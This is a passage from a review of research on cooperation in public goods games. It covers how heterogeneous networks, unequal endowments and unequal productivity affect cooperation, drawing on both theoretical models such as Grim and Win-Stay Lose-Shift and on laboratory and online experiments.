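where M is the size of the cooperating hub's group. For M = 5 the threshold is 0.95, so a cooperating hub with just three leaves wins at any r above 1. In her runs at r = 1.3, with groups of 20 and 10 around the two hubs, cooperators recaptured the whole network whichever hub the defector started from.

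Under the budget rule, a cooperating hub in the star with eight leaves earns more than the defecting leaves once two leaves cooperate. If cooperators instead contribute 1 to every game, the hub contributes 9 in total and needs six cooperating leaves to earn more than the defectors.

Even two cooperating leaves are more than a lone cooperator at a hub starts with. Marta Santos derived the condition for such a cooperator to spread, r > n/(1 − 2/N), where N is the size of the hub's group and n the size of the leaves' groups. The threshold falls as N grows but always stays above n, and once r exceeds n, a player gets back more than it contributes to a leaf's group. A single cooperator therefore cannot spread from a hub while the leaves' groups still pose a dilemma. The simulations started with half the players cooperating, and cooperation's survival at r = 1.25 presumably depends on starting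 with many cooperators.

The hub counts as a cooperator, but it comes close to free riding in each game. In a cooperating leaf's game, the leaf contributes 0.5 and the hub contributes 0.11, yet the hub takes half of the proceeds. The leaf receives 0.46 from that game, whereas it would have received 0.75 playing alone. Meloni, Xia and Moreno (2017), in *Heterogeneous resource allocation can change social hierarchy in public goods games*, call a connection negative when a cooperator contributes so little that the others would do better without it.

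They also let cooperators move their budgets towards the games that had earned them the most in the previous round. The critical r fell further, and with strong reallocation most players put nearly their whole budget into one game. Groups around poorly connected players then produced most of the wealth, and hubs lost their central role.

### Adding up payoffs or averaging them

Hubs earn high payoffs in these models partly because they play more games and the modeller adds up the results. If players in the star compare their average payoff per game instead, the cooperating hub loses its advantage, and other players no longer have a reason to copy it. With four cooperating leaves, the hub averages 0.17 over nine games, while a defecting leaf averages 0.22 over two. At r = 1.5, even when seven of the eight leaves cooperate, the hub still averages less than the remaining defector.

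A fee for taking part has a similar effect. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* examines two-person games in which players pay such a fee, and finds that heterogeneous networks help cooperation when the fee is low. In the star, a fee of 0.16 per game is enough to push the cooperating hub's payoff below that of the defecting leaves, because the hub pays it nine times and each leaf only twice.

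Marta Santos defends adding up. On a regular network, averaging only rescales the selection intensity. On a heterogeneous one, she argues, it treats everyone as equivalent, when the purpose of the network is to represent people who interact more often than others. This is a good argument if players imitate whoever is richest overall. It is much weaker if they judge a strategy by what it earns in a typical interaction, or if each interaction takes time and effort that the model leaves out. The benefit of heterogeneous networks therefore rests on an assumption about what imitators observe. (Players who judge only their own payoff do not copy hubs at all.)

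### Unequal shares on regular graphs

A modeller can also give some players higher returns without giving them more neighbours. Perc (2011) did this in *Does strong heterogeneity promote cooperation by group interactions?*, using a square lattice, a triangular lattice and a random network where everyone has four neighbours. Every cooperator contributed 1 to each of its groups. A player's return from a group was the usual equal share multiplied by 1 + h, where h was a fixed personal trait with an average of zero. Perc drew h from either a uniform distribution or an exponential one, in which most players fall somewhat below the average and a few lie far above it.

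Unequal shares helped cooperators survive. On the square lattice, the critical r fell from the usual 3.74 to 2.45 when h ranged uniformly from −1 to 1, and to 0.45 when h ranged from −10 to 10.

The last figure has little bearing on public goods. The range is so wide that some players receive more than their whole group produced, and 45 per cent have a negative share, so they lose when others contribute. Perc notes that payoffs then override the game, and about half the players cooperate whatever r is. Both lower thresholds are also just below the r at which the luckiest players would recover their own contributions (2.5 for the narrower range and 0.455 for the wider one), so cooperating at the threshold is very nearly in those players' own interest.

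The exponential distribution left the survival threshold about the same but produced fewer cooperators above it. The region in which everyone cooperates shrank on the square lattice and vanished on the random network. Strong inequality supported less cooperation than moderate inequality, whereas earlier work on two-person games had found the reverse. Perc attributes this difference to the indirect links between players who belong to the same groups, which make group games behave differently from games in pairs.

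The star suggests another reason why exponential shares do not work like hubs. A hub is rich because it has many neighbours, so the richest player is also the one that the largest number of players can copy. A favoured player on Perc's lattice has four neighbours, like everyone else. Under the exponential distribution, the most favoured players are also rare and scattered at random, so a favoured defector that has ruined its neighbourhood seldom has a favoured cooperator next to it.

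More inequality is not always better on heterogeneous networks either. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, studied a two-person Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They varied how unequal the players' numbers of neighbours were and found that intermediate levels of inequality gave the best results.

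### Who gains when everyone contributes

Cooperation on a heterogeneous network can leave many cooperators worse off than if nobody had contributed. In the star at r = 1.25, full cooperation gives the hub 2.63 and each leaf −0.05. If everyone defected, all would get zero.

McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2020), in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, studied this problem in general. In their model, a producer gives up some of its own payoff to benefit its neighbours and gets nothing back from its own contribution. They mainly assumed that selection is weak and that payoffs are added up. By their definition, selection favours producers if a single producer is more likely to take over a population of non-producers than a single non-producer is to take over a population of producers.

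They compared three ways of setting costs and benefits. One of their examples is a network of 379 scientists linked by joint papers, with players who compare themselves with all their neighbours before imitating one. Selection favours producers there when the ratio b/c exceeds these values:

| What a producer pays | What its neighbours receive | Critical b/c |
|---|---|---|
| c for each neighbour | b each | 7.21 |
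| c in total | b divided among them | 2.57 |
| c in total | b each | 0.85 |

The middle row resembles the fixed budget of Santos, Santos and Pacheco, and again a fixed total makes cooperation easier to establish than a cost for every neighbour. But at a ratio of 2.57, 75 of the 379 scientists would be worse off with everyone producing than with nobody producing. The ratio has to reach 34 before everyone gains. (The last row describes goods that many people can use at once, such as open-source software, and these can create wealth even when b is less than c.)

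Inequality is extreme on a star network. With 500 players, c = 1 and a benefit of 2 divided among each producer's neighbours, the hub earns 997 under full production, while each of the 499 leaves loses about 1. The mean payoff is still 1, so average welfare alone would not show that nearly everyone loses. If players imitate by the Fermi rule and new strategies appear only rarely, the population spends up to 66 per cent of its time in full production, depending on the selection intensity.

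Selection can even favour production that lowers the population's total payoff. If the benefit in the same star is only 0.1, full production reduces the total payoff by 450, yet the population can spend up to 64 per cent of its time in that state. This happens because a rare strategy most likely arises in a leaf, and production spreads from there more easily than non-production. A producer among non-producers is at a slight disadvantage, but its strategy may reach the hub by luck. Once enough leaves also produce, the hub has the highest payoff and the other players copy it. When a non-producer arises among producers, the hub already has a payoff of almost 49 and will hardly ever copy it.

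McAvoy and colleagues considered two remedies, and both make production harder to establish. In the first, producers put part of the benefit into a pool that everyone shares equally. In a star of 100 players with b/c = 2, the leaves make a net gain once about half the benefit goes into the pool, but this doubles the critical b/c. In the second, well-connected producers give more, so that their neighbours get back what they contributed. The costs then resemble those in the first row of the table, which removes the advantage of the fixed total.

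### An experiment with 1,229 people

All of these models assume that players copy successful neighbours. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people cooperate more on a heterogeneous network. In the experiment, 625 people played on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and another 604 played on a heterogeneous network with between 2 and 16 neighbours each.

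In every round, each person chose to cooperate or defect and played that choice against all neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 points each. A defector earned 10 against a cooperator, who got nothing, and two defectors got nothing. The neighbours stayed the same for 51 rounds. In a control phase of 59 rounds, the same people kept the same number of neighbours, but the experimenters reshuffled their neighbours after every round.

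Cooperation followed nearly the same course on both networks, starting at around 60 per cent, quickly falling to about 40 per cent and then gradually declining to about 30 per cent. In the control phase, cooperation was low from the start. Highly connected people did not cooperate at a reliably different rate from others, but there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

People's choices explain why the network made no difference. Those who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated too. Those who had just defected were not, and if anything took advantage of cooperative neighbours. The researchers call this moody conditional cooperation. The largest payoff difference people saw among their neighbours did not predict their next move. If people do not imitate high earners, a hub has no special influence. *Human behavior in Prisoner's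 Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had reached the same conclusion from a model in which a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators produces the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population.

Other work supports the result. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fitted the same data with a different model, in which people weigh their own gain against conforming to others, and put the final level of cooperation at about 35 per cent on both networks. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed 400 people playing on fixed or changing lattices and noted that such experiments find much less cooperation than the models predict.

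*How costly punishment, diversity, and density of connectivity influence cooperation* replies directly to the experiment with simulations, and reports that diversity in a network favours cooperation if connections are sparse. This does not rebut the experiment, because the simulated players copy their neighbours' strategies, an assumption that the human data call into question. The diversity also came from changing each player's partners every round, while everyone kept exactly four neighbours.

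Participants in the experiment saw their neighbours' payoffs per connection, so a hub with a large total did not look rich. This matches the averaged comparison in the models, under which hubs lose much of their advantage. The finding that people ignored payoffs therefore applies to payoffs per connection, and they might have reacted differently to totals.

Cooperators in the experiment also took a separate risk with each neighbour, as they do under a fixed cost per game. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* reports simulations of two-person games in which scale-free networks helped cooperators much more when each cooperator split one cost among all its neighbours than when each game had a fixed cost. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the claim that a heterogeneous network is enough to make people cooperate, but it did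 not test a fixed budget split among neighbours, for which the models predict the largest effect.

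## Repeated games between players with unequal endowments and productivity

When the same group interacts repeatedly, the threat that others will stop contributing can sustain cooperation even if nobody copies a successful neighbour. If players are equally productive, this threat works best when their endowments are also equal. Hauser and colleagues also worked out when the threat is strong enough to sustain cooperation among players who differ in both endowment and productivity. In that case, cooperation is easier to sustain when the more productive players are richer, as long as they are not too much richer.

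### Endowment and productivity as fixed traits

In each round of the model, player i contributes some fraction of its endowment eᵢ. This contribution is multiplied by the player's productivity rᵢ, and all G players share the resulting pool equally. Each player's endowment and productivity are fixed. The endowments add up to 1, so redistribution changes players' shares without changing the total.

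Every player's productivity lies between 1 and the group size G, so a player still does better in a single round by free riding. In a group of two, a player with productivity 1.9 gets back 0.95 of each unit contributed and loses 0.05, while one with productivity 1.3 gets back 0.65 and loses 0.35.

Hauser and colleagues take productivities as given and ask how best to distribute endowments. They argue that money is easier to redistribute than skill, at least in the short run. The total amount of money also provides a natural budget, whereas it is unclear what holding total skill constant would mean. *Fostering Sustainable Cooperation through Strategic Resource Allocation and Utilization on Social Networks* (2025) extends the model to players who belong to several groups at once and can divide their endowments among those groups.

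Players with unequal endowments can still earn the same in this game. If everyone contributes their full endowment, nobody keeps anything and the pool is shared equally, so a rich player gains less from cooperation than a poor one.

### Grim and the condition for full cooperation

Game theorists use the name Grim for the strategy described earlier, in which a player contributes everything until someone holds back and nothing from then on.

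Suppose everyone uses Grim, and player i considers withholding its endowment. Its immediate gain is the same as in a single round:

g = (1 − rᵢ/G) · eᵢ

From the next round on, nobody contributes. Player i then misses its share of what the others would have produced, which is

B = (1/G) · Σ rⱼeⱼ, summed over all the other players j

It also goes on saving g, so each later round costs it B − g. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), and withholding does not pay if

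δ/(1 − δ) · (B − g) ≥ g

Multiply both sides by 1 − δ, and the terms in δg cancel. What remains is δB ≥ g, or in full

(δ/G) · Σ rⱼeⱼ ≥ (1 − rᵢ/G) · eᵢ

Full cooperation is possible exactly when this condition holds for every player who has an endowment. If all players have the same productivity r, it reduces to the condition given earlier.

No threat is stronger than Grim's, because the worst the others can do to a player is contribute nothing, which leaves the player with only its own endowment. The threat is also credible, because once everyone has stopped contributing, a player who resumed alone would lose money. Hauser and colleagues prove on these grounds that if any set of strategies can sustain full cooperation, Grim can.

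### Two players with productivities of 1.9 and 1.3

When the two players have equal endowments, the more productive player, who loses 0.05 per unit contributed, keeps contributing as long as δ is at least 0.08. The less productive player loses 0.35 per unit and needs a δ of at least 0.37. Full cooperation requires both players to contribute, so the threshold for the pair is 0.37.

Moving some of the endowment to the more productive player lowers the less productive player's threshold, because that player then has less to withhold and more to lose if the other stops contributing. The more productive player's threshold rises, but it can rise considerably before it prevents cooperation.

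| Share of the more productive player | Lowest δ for the more productive player | Lowest δ for the less productive player | Lowest δ for full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.03 | 1.11 | impossible |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 69% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 1.46 | 0.02 | impossible |

The best split is the one at which both players need the same δ. For two players, Hauser and colleagues derive the ratio

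e₁/e₂ = √[r₂(2 − r₂) / (r₁(2 − r₁))]

With r₁ = 1.9 and r₂ = 1.3, the endowment ratio is √(0.91/0.19), or about 2.19 to 1 in favour of the more productive player. The required continuation probability falls from 0.37 to 0.17. If the two productivities are equal, the fraction under the root is 1, so the endowments should be equal too.

Whether differences in productivity help or harm cooperation depends on the endowments. With equal endowments, two players who both have a productivity of 1.6, the average of 1.9 and 1.3, need a δ of 0.25 to sustain cooperation. The pair with unequal productivity needs a higher δ if its endowments are equal and a lower one if they are split 2.19 to 1.

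Unequal endowments can also raise the total payoff, which under full cooperation is the sum of each player's productivity times its endowment. Equal endowments give the pair 1.6, or 0.8 each, while the most favourable split gives 1.71, or about 0.86 each. Even the player who gives up part of its endowment is better off, as long as both keep contributing everything.

### How much inequality is too much

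In this example, full cooperation is impossible if the more productive player has less than 27 per cent or more than 93 per cent of the total endowment. Every game of this kind has such limits. As one player's share approaches the whole endowment, the others have almost nothing to withhold in return, so B shrinks towards zero, but the rich player's gain from withholding does not shrink because its productivity is below G. Hauser and colleagues prove that such limits exist in any public goods game in which payoffs change continuously and each contribution benefits the other players and the group as a whole but lowers the contributor's own payoff.

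Within these limits, cooperation may require considerable inequality. In one example, three players have productivities of 2.9, 1.5 and 1.1. At δ = 0.3, equal endowments cannot sustain full cooperation because the two less productive players would both withhold their contributions. Cooperation becomes possible if the most productive player receives four fifths of the endowment, the second one fifth and the third nothing.

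Even the player with no endowment may prefer this arrangement. At δ = 0.5, full cooperation is possible with either distribution, and each player then earns about 0.61 with equal endowments and 0.87 with unequal ones. But a player with no endowment depends entirely on the other two and gets nothing if cooperation breaks down, whereas with equal endowments it would still have a third of the total endowment.

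The agreement also depends on everyone getting an equal share of the pool. Hauser and colleagues consider another game in which players are equally productive but benefit from the public good to different degrees. In a group with benefit shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, a productivity of 1.5 and δ = 0.5, full cooperation again fails with equal endowments but becomes possible with endowments of 0, one fifth and four fifths. The player who benefits least then earns 0.15 from full cooperation. That player would have earned a third with equal endowments and no contributions, and so has good reason to oppose the unequal endowments.

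Unequal endowments can help players who are identical in every other way if returns are not proportional to contributions. In a three-player example where the two largest contributions earn an extra return, equal endowments require a δ of at least 0.4, while splitting the whole endowment between two of the players requires only 0.2. Equal endowments are therefore certain to be best only in a linear game between players with the same productivity and the same benefit.

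When players differ in productivity but share the benefits equally, any set of endowments that allows full cooperation also allows it if the same endowments are reassigned so that more productive players get the larger ones.

### Learning by introspection

Full cooperation is stable when the cooperation condition holds, but players who start out defecting may never reach it. To study whether they do, Hauser and colleagues needed a learning rule, but imitation is unreliable among unequal players.

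They introduced a rule called introspection dynamics. In each step, a randomly chosen player considers a random alternative strategy and compares its current payoff with what the alternative would have earned against the same opponents. The Fermi function again gives the probability of switching, with the alternative's payoff in place of another player's.

Like the self-evaluation rule, introspection uses only a player's own payoffs. But the player compares its payoff with what it would earn from another strategy, given its own endowment and productivity, instead of with a fixed aspiration level. *The Cooperation Ceiling* reports that rules based on other players' payoffs have an upper limit on the rate of cooperation in unequal populations, and that introspection can exceed this limit.

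However, introspecting players must know how the others would have responded, over the whole course of a repeated game, to a strategy they themselves have never tried. The rule is best read as a stand-in for trial and error by players who stay in the same position for a long time.

Hauser and colleagues started their simulations with unconditional defectors. The players' strategies depended only on the previous round, and players occasionally made errors, such as withholding when they meant to contribute. In the main simulations, the selection intensity β was 1,000, so players almost always adopted a better strategy and rejected a worse one.

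Grim does badly in these conditions because a single error ends cooperation for good. Win-Stay Lose-Shift sustains cooperation instead. Its players contribute everything if all players gave the same fraction of their endowments in the previous round, and nothing otherwise. If one player withholds by mistake, everyone withholds in the next round. Since they have then all given the same fraction, zero, they all contribute again in the round after that. In the simulations, strategies like Tit-for-Tat, which repeat the other player's last move, usually broke up a group of defectors first, and Win-Stay Lose-Shift then replaced those strategies.

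Forgiveness makes the threat weaker. A player who withholds gains g and loses B − g in only one later round, which happens with probability δ. Win-Stay Lose-Shift is therefore an equilibrium only if

δ(B − g) ≥ g

If Grim can sustain cooperation at continuation probabilities of d or higher, Win-Stay Lose-Shift can do so only at d/(1 − d) or higher. When d is greater than one half, this threshold exceeds one, so Win-Stay Lose-Shift can never sustain cooperation. For two players, the endowment split that is best for Grim is also best for Win-Stay Lose-Shift.

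Five two-player cases show how closely the simulations follow this stricter condition. Player 1 is more productive than player 2 in the last three. In the simulations, each round was always followed by another.

| Productivities | Player 1's share | Lowest δ for Grim | Lowest δ for Win-Stay Lose-Shift | Substantial cooperation in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.6 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.33 | yes |
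| 1.6 and 1.6 | 75% | 0.75 | none | no |
| 1.9 and 1.3 | 50% | 0.37 | 0.58 | yes |
| 1.9 and 1.3 | 75% | 0.23 | 0.30 | yes |
| 1.9 and 1.3 | 25% | none | none | no |

The second row is the most informative. Perfectly reliable players could sustain full cooperation there with Grim, but players who make errors and learn by introspection mostly end up defecting. The cooperation condition is therefore necessary for full cooperation in the model but is not enough to predict it. (The poorer player also learns less accurately in the unequal cases. It has less at stake, so payoff differences have less influence on its choices.)

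Cooperation rises and falls even in the favourable cases, because players occasionally adopt a worse strategy by chance. Hauser and colleagues nevertheless found the same order of the five cases for every game length, error rate and selection intensity they tried. The main pattern also held when players could contribute part of their endowment, and when they could use strategies with a much longer memory, although cooperation was then somewhat rarer. Hauser and colleagues' experiment with pairs of people agreed with the main predictions. Wang and colleagues later found that inequality can raise total payoffs when returns are linear but lowers them when returns depend on a threshold.

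### The most resilient distribution in larger groups

The formula for the best split covers only two players, but Hübner and colleagues solved the problem for groups of any size in 2024. They call a distribution of endowments resilience-maximizing if it allows full cooperation at the lowest δ.

Their method starts by rearranging the cooperation condition so that player i's endowment stands alone:

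eᵢ ≤ δ · Σ [rⱼ/(G − rᵢ)] · eⱼ, summed over all the other players j

The fractions rⱼ/(G − rᵢ) form a square matrix D with zeros on the diagonal. Each entry measures how much player j's contributions can do to keep player i contributing. In the pair with productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the entries are 1.3/0.1 = 13 and 1.9/0.7 = 2.71. One unit from the less productive player can sustain a contribution of up to 13δ from the more productive one, while one unit from the more productive player can sustain only up to 2.71δ from the less productive one.

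Multiplying a list of endowments by D usually changes their proportions. For a matrix like D, exactly one set of positive shares keeps its proportions, with every share growing by the same factor. This set is the Perron eigenvector, and the factor is its eigenvalue. Hübner and colleagues prove that these shares are the resilience-maximizing endowments, and that the lowest possible δ is 1 divided by the factor. In the two-player example, shares of 69 and 31 per cent both grow by a factor of 5.94, and 1/5.94 is the 0.17 found above.

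At these shares, every player is exactly indifferent between contributing and withholding at the lowest δ. The cooperation condition then implies that each share is proportional to

1 / (G − (1 − δ)rᵢ)

More productive players have a smaller denominator, so they receive more. Every player receives something, and the differences are large only if some player's productivity is close to G.

Hübner and colleagues illustrate this with three groups whose productivities vary by the same amount. In a group of three with productivities of 1.6, 1.3 and 1.1, the best endowments are almost equal, and cooperation needs a δ of at least 0.62. When all three productivities are higher by 1.399, the most productive player, at 2.999, gets back nearly all it contributes. That player should receive about 93 per cent of the endowment, and a δ of 0.005 is enough. In a group of six, with two players at each of these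 higher productivities, the best distribution is again nearly equal. The most productive players receive only about 10 per cent more than the least productive, and the required δ is 0.238.

As a group grows and productivities stay the same, the best distribution of endowments approaches equality. In a very large group, everyone gets back only a tiny part of what they contribute, so differences in productivity hardly affect how much a player loses by contributing. The argument that giving more to productive players stabilises cooperation therefore applies mainly to small groups.

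### Resilience against welfare

A group that is certain to meet many more times has little need for resilience and may prefer the distribution that gives the highest total payoff among those that allow full cooperation at the actual δ. Hübner and colleagues call this distribution efficiency-maximizing and find that it is more unequal than the resilience-maximizing one by any measure of inequality, with two exceptions. The result does not hold when everyone is equally productive, because all distributions then produce the same total, or when δ is so low that only one distribution allows full cooperation.

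Total payoff rises whenever endowment moves to a more productive player, so the best policy for welfare is to keep moving it until any further shift would make a player stop contributing. With two players, the more productive player (player 1) then has δr₂/(2 − r₁) times the other's endowment. For productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, this ratio is 13δ, so at δ = 0.9 the more productive player would receive 92 per cent of the total endowment. With that division, a slight fall in δ would make full cooperation impossible.

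In their three-player example, the productivities are 2.7, 1.5 and 1.1. The table adds equal endowments for comparison, and the last column assumes that every player always contributes their full endowment.

| Distribution | Shares, from most to least productive | Lowest δ | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.45 | 1.767 |
| Resilience-maximizing | 51%, 26%, 23% | 0.24 | 2.025 |
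| Efficiency-maximizing at δ = 0.3 | 59%, 33%, 8% | 0.30 | 2.174 |
| Best in the simulations | 65%, 35%, 0% | 0.37 | 2.280 |

Equal endowments are the worst of the four for both resilience and welfare. Going from the second row to the third raises welfare by about 7 per cent but leaves no margin between the lowest workable δ and the actual one.

The simulations again used introspection, errors, and strategies based on the previous round. The average total payoff was highest, at 1.729, when the least productive player received no endowment. The efficiency-maximizing distribution at δ = 0.3 gives that player 8 per cent. The results differ because the simulations did not discount future rounds, which amounts to setting δ close to 1.

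At δ = 0.3, the two more productive players would have too little to lose by defecting if the third player did not contribute. By the cooperation condition, these two can sustain cooperation on their own once δ reaches 1/3. The group then produces more if they hold the third player's endowment, because their contributions are multiplied by 2.7 or 1.5 instead of 1.1. The third player still receives a third of the pool.

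In the simulations, the best split of the endowment between the first two players was 65 to 35. Without discounting, Grim could support a split as unequal as 83 to 17, but Win-Stay Lose-Shift fails beyond 71 to 29. The best split is less unequal than even the Win-Stay Lose-Shift limit, presumably because errors and chance changes of strategy make cooperation fragile near it. Even with this split, the players achieved only 57 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation (0.729 out of 1.28).

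For the pair with productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, Hauser and colleagues reported that the best split in their simulations was close to the resilience-maximizing one, which gives the more productive player 69 per cent. Hübner and colleagues simulated a wider range of settings and found that the best split usually lay between the splits that theoretically maximize resilience and efficiency. At the most favourable error rate, 4.3 per cent, the best split gave the more productive player 79 per cent. Stronger selection moved the best split towards efficiency, while noisier conditions tended to favour resilience.

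Occasional errors can help sustain cooperation. Without errors, Win-Stay Lose-Shift players and unconditional cooperators behave identically, so unconditional cooperators can spread by chance and leave the group open to defectors. With occasional errors, a Win-Stay Lose-Shift player who withholds by mistake keeps withholding against an unconditional cooperator and earns more. When errors are too frequent, conditional strategies stop working.

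### Contributions that vary over time

All these results assume that each player contributes the same amount in every round. In *Time-Dependent Strategies in Repeated Asymmetric Public Goods Games*, Hübner, Hilbe and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption and found that contributions that vary over time can sustain some outcomes that constant contributions cannot.

Their main example is a pair with productivities of 1.5 and 1.1. If the players may contribute any amount, they can sustain some constant contributions once δ reaches 0.522, but equal constant contributions only once it reaches 0.6. Between these values, they can still contribute equal discounted totals over the whole game if they vary the amounts from round to round.

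Varying contributions from round to round can also increase the return on each unit contributed, because it lets a group get more from its most productive member. At δ = 0.9, the most efficient constant arrangement has the more productive player contributing 10 per round and the other about 5.05. The more productive player makes a small profit, so it would still take part if it had to contribute alone in the first round. That extra round raises the surplus per unit contributed from 0.366 to 0.375, but it takes away the more productive player's whole profit, leaving it no better off than if nobody had ever contributed.

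In the standard model, players cannot save an endowment to contribute in a later round. Hübner and colleagues show that constant contributions then always achieve the highest possible welfare, so varying contributions over time cannot raise the total payoff. This changes if players can save their endowments at an interest rate that exactly offsets the discounting of future rounds. With the best endowments for each case, the highest total payoff in the example is 1.366 without savings and 1.375 with them.

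Savings help more when the endowments are badly distributed. If the more productive player has only 20 per cent of the total endowment, full cooperation is not sustainable, and the best total payoff without savings is 1.13. One simple savings plan raises it to 1.164, still far below what a better distribution would achieve. When all players are equally productive, varying contributions over time does not improve efficiency, and savings cannot raise welfare above the maximum that the best distribution allows.

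## Experiments with unequal players: proportional and threshold returns

When returns are proportional to contributions, experiments with real money mostly support the theory of repeated games. Unequal endowments reduce cooperation among equally productive players, but can raise the total payoff of a group whose more productive members are richer. When a group has to reach a threshold instead, unequal endowments can do harm even if the richer player is more productive, because rich and poor players disagree about how much each should give.

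### Unequal endowments alone

The older experiments, several of which Hauser and colleagues review, seem to conflict, but they did not all measure the same thing. Cherry, Kroll and Shogren (2005) found that unequal groups contributed less than equal ones in a game with proportional returns, whether players had earned their endowments in a quiz or received them at random. Buckley and Croson (2006) gave half the players in each group 25 tokens per round and the other half 50. Both halves contributed about the same number of tokens, so the richer players gave about half as large a share of what they had. The experiment had no equal groups for comparison, so it could not show whether inequality lowered total contributions.

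Chan and colleagues (1999) found that inequality generally raised contributions. But returns in their game were not proportional, and some players had a selfish reason to contribute even if nobody else did. So the result doesn't contradict the other two, which concern games where a player always earns more by free riding.

A few experiments with proportional returns also found no effect of inequality, or a positive one. Suchon and Théroude (2025), in *Cooperation across the inequality divide*, pooled the data from 24 published experiments of this kind, with 7,650 participants in groups of three to five. On average, equal groups contributed 58.6 per cent of their endowments and unequal groups 45.6 per cent. Most of the difference came from the rich, meaning those with more than the median endowment in their group, who gave 43.2 per cent. The poor gave 55.3 per cent, close to the average in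 equal groups.

The pooled data also show how the degree of inequality matters. Suchon and Théroude measured it by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same endowment and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. Their statistical model predicts these contributions:

| Gini coefficient | Share given by the poor | Share given by the rich |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 56.2% | 52.6% |
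| 0.125 | 55.2% | 49.0% |
| 0.25 | 53.1% | 41.0% |
| 0.45 | 50.5% | 30.7% |

The rich give a much smaller share as inequality grows. The share given by the poor falls slightly, but this could be due to chance. In most of the experiments, players were made rich or poor at random. But the degree of inequality was not randomly assigned to laboratories, so other differences between the experiments may explain some of the pattern, although the model controls for many of them.

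If people contributed in order to make payoffs more equal, the rich should give a larger share than the poor. Suchon and Théroude propose instead that people care about money and about giving a similar share to everyone else. Suppose a player with endowment e expects the others to give a share ŝ on average, and let w be how strongly the player dislikes deviating from it. The player's best share is then

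s = ŝ − (1 − r/G) · e / (2w)

With r/G = 0.4 and w = 120, a player with 20 tokens gives 5 percentage points less than the expected average, and a player with 80 tokens gives 20 points less. The rich player gives a smaller share because each percentage point costs four times as many tokens, while the discomfort of giving a smaller share than the others is the same.

This explanation fits the first round poorly. If rich and poor players expect the same from others, the formula implies that the gap between them should widen with inequality from the start. In the data, the gap depends on the degree of inequality only in later rounds, perhaps because rich players need a few rounds to notice how much a high share costs them.

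### Matching wealth to productivity

Hauser and colleagues ran an experiment that varied endowments and productivity together. They recruited 436 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and had them play in pairs for at least 20 rounds. After that, each round had a 50% chance of being the last. Both players knew each other's endowment and productivity.

Inequality is aligned if the more productive player is richer, and misaligned if the less productive player is richer. The surplus is the amount by which a pair's total payoff exceeded its total endowment, as a percentage of that endowment. The last column shows what the surplus would have been if both players had always contributed everything.

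| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Share contributed | Surplus | Highest possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 72.2% | 43.3% | 60% |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 49.0% | 29.4% | 60% |
| Unequal productivity | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 72.8% | 43.8% | 60% |
| Aligned inequality | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 73.5% | 55.1% | 75% |
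| Misaligned inequality | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 45.5% | 23.1% | 45% |

Aligned inequality produced the highest surplus because more of the money came from the player with a productivity of 1.9. Players in this treatment gave practically the same share as players with unequal productivity and equal endowments.

The theory also predicts that aligned inequality makes cooperation easier to sustain. The experiment provides no evidence of this, but it was not a good test, because with at least 20 rounds to play, pairs with equal endowments already had enough to lose from a breakdown to keep cooperating. A proper test would need games that are likely to end soon.

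Under aligned inequality, the poorer player earned 70.8 tokens per round, only slightly less than the roughly 72 earned when endowments were equal. The richer player earned 84.2.

Under misaligned inequality, the richer player gave 39.7 per cent and the poorer one 62.9 per cent. Full cooperation would have earned each of them 72.5 tokens per round, but the richer player had no reason to aim for it because they would have had 75 if nobody had contributed. In 12.4 per cent of rounds, both gave exactly 25 tokens, which was all of the poorer player's tokens and a third of the richer player's. The richer player matched or exceeded the partner's previous share in only 45 per cent of rounds, compared with at least 70 per cent for players in every other role and treatment.

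If misaligned pairs had contributed at the same rate as aligned pairs, their surplus would still have been about 33 per cent. So of the 32-percentage-point difference between the two treatments, about 22 points come from the lower productivity of the money and about 10 from people contributing less of it.

Wang and colleagues' 2026 experiment is much larger, with 16 treatments and more than 1,600 students at Beijing Normal University. In ten treatments, pairs shared a total endowment of 48 tokens per round, divided either 24/24 or 36/12. Five of these had proportional returns and five had a threshold. Participants in pairs played the game twice, the second time with a new partner and in the opposite role. The other six treatments used groups of four, with two players of each type.

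With proportional returns, the pairs behaved much like those in the online experiment. They contributed about 70 per cent of their endowments under full equality, unequal productivity and aligned inequality. They contributed significantly less when only endowments differed and under misaligned inequality, where contributions were lowest, at about 55 per cent. Both players contributed their full endowments in 43.5 per cent of rounds under aligned inequality, 26.1 per cent when only endowments differed, and 18.3 per cent under misaligned inequality. Aligned inequality again produced the highest surplus and misaligned inequality the lowest.

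In all three treatments with unequal endowments, payoffs were more equal than endowments, and the reduction in inequality was largest under aligned inequality. The rich usually gave more tokens than the poor but a smaller share of their endowments, and everyone then received an equal part of the pool.

The one difference in groups of four was that aligned and misaligned groups contributed at similar rates, although aligned inequality still produced the highest surplus. An earlier experiment by van Gerwen and colleagues (2018), in which groups of three played six rounds, also found no difference in contributions. Hauser and colleagues attributed that earlier result to the short game and to instructions that described a workplace where the employer provided training.

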